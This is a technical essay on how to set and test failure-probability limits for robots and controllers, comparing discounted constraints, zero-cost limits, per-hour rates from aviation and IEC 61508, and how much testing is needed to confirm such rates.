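For physical machines, the minimum hazard often comes from random disturbances. Engineers commonly model these as Gaussian noise, which has no upper bound. Fochesato, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* that such noise eventually drives the linear systems they study out of the safe set with probability 1. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) therefore analyses the probability of leaving the safe set within K steps.

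Bounded disturbances allow an exception. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) computes a robust invariant set, a region that the system can't leave under any disturbance within the assumed bounds, so a system that starts there stays safe forever with probability 1. For some states outside the region, the method can also give a positive lower bound on the probability of staying safe forever. Yun and colleagues' certified region around an equilibrium has a similar role. But the guarantee holds only if disturbances stay within the assumed bounds. A household robot may meet a wet floor or a running child, and if the bounds are wide enough to include them, there may be no such region.

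The designer of such a robot has to choose a time horizon, a failure rate or a discount factor.

### The case for discounting

Control engineers have a better reason to discount than mathematical habit. Yan, Goulart and Cannon (2018), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints*, consider a controller that plans several moves ahead, makes the first move, and then plans again. Each plan must meet the safety limit. If the noise is unbounded, one large shock can leave the system in a state from which no plan meets a fixed limit, so the controller has no valid move.

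One method limits the discounted sum of violation probabilities to e. After each step, the controller takes the rest of its previous plan, corrects it for the latest shock, and calculates a bound on the discounted violations that this plan would cause. That bound becomes the new limit, so at least one plan always meets it. The limit may rise after a bad shock, but the original limit provably still holds when measured from the start.

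The drawback is that the constraint controls the distant future only weakly. Under a standard choice of settings, their controller gradually converges to the one an engineer would use with no safety constraint, and they acknowledge that the constraint ignores long-run behaviour. In their example, γ is 0.9 and the limit e is 3.5, while the largest possible sum is 10. A system in violation at every step from step 10 onwards would meet this limit. Their controller did much better in simulation, with a sum of about 0.83, because the method overestimates violation probabilities when it knows only the mean and variance of the noise.

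An extended version, *Stochastic MPC with Dynamic Feedback Gain Selection and Discounted Probabilistic Constraints* (Yan, Goulart and Cannon, 2020), describes discounting as a way to make the constraint well defined and to prioritize the near future. That seems reasonable when a violation is temporary and minor, such as a room that gets too warm for ten minutes, but it is a poor reason to give almost no weight to a serious injury next week.

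### When a discounted limit means what it says

If the first violation has a cost of 1, J ≤ 0.01 caps the chance of failure before the random stop at 1 per cent. This cap applies to the real machine if its lifetime has the distribution implied by γ. Suppose a rental company recalls its legged robots at random, after a month on average, for reasons unrelated to their condition. With γ = 1 − 1/51,840,000, or about 0.99999998, the limit caps the chance of a fall before recall at 1 per cent. With γ = 0.99, the limit would cap that chance at 1 per cent only if the company recalled its robots after five seconds on average. The limit is also accurate if someone restarts the robot at the assumed rate, but it then applies separately to each period between restarts.

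When the limit is exactly zero, the choice of γ makes no difference. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue that the limit should be zero whenever a violation would be catastrophic. They accept positive limits for costs such as wear or energy use, but see no meaningful "acceptable" number of collisions with people. They also object that a positive limit mixes up the safety requirement with a setting that engineers tune. When they raised the limit from 0 to 15 for existing algorithms, policies on the easier tasks became much less safe without earning much more reward.

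A zero limit is hard to train for. In a Lagrangian method the penalty weight can only rise, because the cost is never below the limit, so the result depends heavily on the weight's initial value. SB-TRPO finds the largest cost reduction available among policies close to the current one and requires only a fixed fraction of it (75 per cent in the main experiments), which leaves room to improve the reward in the same update. Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealised version reaches zero cost in finite models if any policy can.

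If no policy can, the idealised version converges to the lowest achievable J, and the choice of γ matters again. As with learned survival values, a low γ can then rank a policy under which every robot eventually falls above one under which most robots never fall.

The practical version also did not eliminate violations. In three of seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, at least 98 per cent of episodes had no violation, but in the four harder tasks only 66 to 79 per cent did. Some other algorithms were safer on the harder tasks, with up to 93 per cent of episodes free of violations, but they usually earned little or negative reward. If 66 per cent of episodes are safe and episodes are independent, the chance of ten safe episodes in a row is 1.6 per cent. Wagner and colleagues recommend additional safeguards once the policy is in use.

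### If nobody knows the termination hazard

The rental company may not know how often it will recall robots. Schultheis and colleagues represent this uncertainty with a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions over positive numbers, with shape α₀ and rate β₀. If the hazard is λ per second, the chance of still running after t seconds is e^(−λt). Averaged over the gamma distribution, this becomes

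S(t) = (1 + t/β₀)^(−α₀).

The expected hazard of 2/(10 + t) used earlier corresponds to α₀ = 2 and β₀ = 10 seconds. The chance that the system is still running is then 25 per cent after ten seconds, 2 per cent after a minute and about eight in a million after an hour.

No single γ gives these weights. A γ of 0.99 matches the starting hazard, but its weight after a minute is 0.000006 instead of 0.02. A γ of about 0.9968 gives the right weight after a minute, but its weight after ten seconds is 0.52, about twice what it should be, and its weight after an hour is around 10⁻¹⁰¹ instead of 0.000008.

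For a fixed policy, a designer can get the right answer by calculating J with many discount factors and averaging the results, weighted by the belief. But the best policy may change over time as the expected remaining lifetime grows. If α₀ is 1 or less, the weights add up to infinity, so a steady cost has an infinite total, which is the problem discounting was meant to solve. A limit on the first violation remains usable because it limits a probability, which cannot exceed 1.

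### A limit per hour

Aviation regulators avoid the problem by limiting failures per unit of time. The FAA's guidance document *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets lower limits for more severe failures. A failure that would kill several people should have an average probability of about 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour. The limit is 10⁻⁷ for a failure that could seriously injure or kill a small number of people, and 10⁻⁵ for one that significantly reduces safety margins.

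According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, aircraft systems had been causing about four accidents per 10 million flight hours, so regulators set a target of less than one. They assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could cause a fatal accident and divided the target among them, which gives each failure a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The rate still depends on a time horizon. The FAA wants convincing evidence that a catastrophic failure will not occur during the operational life of all aircraft of the same type. If a fleet flies a total of 60 million hours, a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour gives an expected 0.06 occurrences of each such failure. The agency treats the numbers as guidelines and also requires that no single fault can cause a catastrophe.

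Industrial standards use similar rates. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, describes the four levels of IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems. For a safety function that runs continuously, the strictest level allows between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, and the least strict allows between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. A function needed less than once a year on average, such as an emergency shutdown, instead has a limit on the probability that it fails when needed.

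By comparison, the discounted limit of 0.01 allows the legged robot a constant hazard of 0.000101 per step. At 72,000 steps an hour, that is about 7.3 falls per hour of walking, or more than 700,000 times the highest rate in the least strict level.

The IEC defines *average frequency of a dangerous failure per hour* as an average over a given period. Because the period is finite, a single permanent failure still counts, whereas its contribution to a long-run average would shrink to zero. But an average can hide a rising hazard. A machine with zero hazard for nine years and a hazard of 10⁻⁵ per hour in the tenth averages 10⁻⁶ per hour over the decade. A rate limit therefore needs to be combined with maintenance. Lundteigen describes how operators record failures, recalculate the rate, and replace equipment or test it more often if the rate is too high.

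### A probability limit that starts again

A designer can instead limit the chance of failure over the next n steps, and keep renewing the limit during use. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for driving. It adds up the failure probabilities of consecutive blocks of n steps, so the total grows at most in proportion to time. *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* (2026) likewise bounds the cumulative risk over successive plans.

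In effect this limits the failure rate, except that the designer also decides how far ahead the controller must look. If a robot has a 1 per cent chance of failing each day, its chance of failing is 26 per cent over 30 days and 97 per cent over a year.

The window has to be long enough for the system to get back to safety. For example, the robot that is 50 seconds' walk from its charger and has 50 seconds of charge left would turn back at once if its controller used a two-minute window. With a 20-second window, the controller would detect the danger only when it was too late to turn back. Every step in the window has the same weight, so a fall after 50 seconds counts as much as one after five.

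A limit that is renewed with each new plan may become impossible to meet after bad luck. *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (Wang and Gros, 2021) studies missions of fixed length that must stay safe with a required probability, say 95 per cent. Among runs that are still safe halfway through, the chance of finishing safely is at least 95 per cent on average, but on an unlucky run it may be far lower, and there may be no new plan that restores it. The paper therefore requires each new plan's probability of finishing safely to be at least a set fraction of the old plan's, both calculated from the current state. The old plan always meets this requirement, and the designer chooses the fractions so that the whole mission still meets its limit. The paper leaves planning windows that move forward with the system to future work.

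*PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner et al., 2026) shows how to use a sample of past disturbances to certify a set of states from which the system stays safe for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^k, where ε is the accepted risk per step. A controller can renew this guarantee for as long as the system remains in that set. Like a discounted limit imposed from every state, the guarantee covers the states the system actually reaches, not just the starting one.

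*Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) sets the allowed rate of risk directly. Its planner has a budget for collision risk, subtracts the risk of each action, and adds a fixed amount δ at every step. The chance of a collision over T steps is at most the starting budget plus δT. Unused budget still accumulates, so a long safe period can allow one risky move. But it grows by a constant amount per step, whereas the budget behind a discounted limit grows by a constant percentage and is soon large enough to allow any action.

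### Converting a limit

Suppose the owner of the legged robot accepts a 5 per cent chance of a fall in a million steps, which is about 14 hours. *DiffCVaR* (2026) gives the conversion to a limit per step. To keep the risk over K steps at or below ε, the risk at each step, given that the system is still safe, can be at most

1 − (1 − ε)^(1/K).

Allowing a 5 per cent chance of a fall (ε = 0.05) over K = 1,000,000 steps gives a hazard of 5.1 × 10⁻⁸ per step, or about one fall per 271 hours. Over a month of continuous running, the same hazard gives a 93 per cent chance of a fall, so the owner has to consider the period carefully before choosing the percentage.

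If the hazard is constant, the corresponding discounted limit at γ = 0.99 is

d = h/(1 − γ + γh) ≈ 5.1 × 10⁻⁶.

A designer who set d = 0.05 because the owner accepts a 5 per cent risk would allow a hazard about 10,000 times too high.

Even the correct conversion assumes a constant hazard. To guarantee a failure probability of at most 5 per cent over a million steps, regardless of when failures occur, the general bound requires d to be about 10⁻⁴³⁶⁶, which is too small for ordinary software to represent. A higher γ permits a larger d, as the table shows.

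| γ | Limit d that matches 5% in a million steps if the hazard is constant | Largest possible chance of failure in a million steps under that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 100% |
| 0.9999 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 100% |
| 0.999999 | 0.049 | 13% |
| 0.99999999 | 0.84 | 85% |

The best of these has an effective horizon of a million steps, the same as the running time. With a much longer horizon, d has to be large enough to cover failures after the first million steps, and a system could use that allowance earlier. Even the best choice allows a failure probability of up to 13 per cent, when the owner asked for 5, so a designer should directly constrain the probability over a million steps if possible.

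### Testing the limit

Suppose a tester wants to be 95 per cent confident that a constant hazard is no higher than 5.1 × 10⁻⁸. If the robot completes n steps without a fall, n has to be large enough that a robot with a higher hazard would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of doing the same:

(1 − h)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≈ 3/h.

This comes to about 58 million steps, or 34 days of continuous running. One fall during the test raises the requirement to about 92 million steps. The robot needs to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. With a hazard one-tenth of the limit, it would complete the 58 million steps without a fall about 74 per cent of the time.

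A discounted limit is no quicker to check than a limit over the whole period that the owner asked about. With discounting, each test run can stop at random after 100 steps on average, and J is the chance of a fall per run. Confirming that J is at most 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ takes about 584,000 runs without a fall, or about 58 million steps. These short runs also show almost nothing about wear. Testing 59 robots for a million steps each takes about the same number of steps and covers the whole period.

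A weaker standard of proof requires less testing. If the tester starts with a nearly flat belief about the hazard, 19 million steps without a fall are enough for the gamma formula to give an expected 5 per cent chance of a fall in the next million steps. However, this figure is an average over all the hazards that are still plausible, some of which are well above the limit.

The same arithmetic applies to software. Shen, Zhang and colleagues added a system that restores forgotten instructions and checks each action before the agent carries it out. With this system, GPT-5.5 had no violations of the kind they were studying in 515 runs (103 scenarios, five times each). Even if all the runs were independent, this result would be compatible with a violation rate of up to 0.6 per cent per task. At that rate, a violation would be more likely than not within 120 tasks.

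Testing alone is impractical for the strictest limits. Confirming a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years for a single aircraft. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, and relies on analysis of the design and on controls over how manufacturers develop it. If two independent parts each fail with probability 10⁻⁵ in a given hour, and only the failure of both is dangerous, the probability of a dangerous failure in that hour is 10⁻¹⁰. Engineers can test each part in a few hundred thousand hours, but they also have to show that no common cause, such as a fire or a software error, would disable both.
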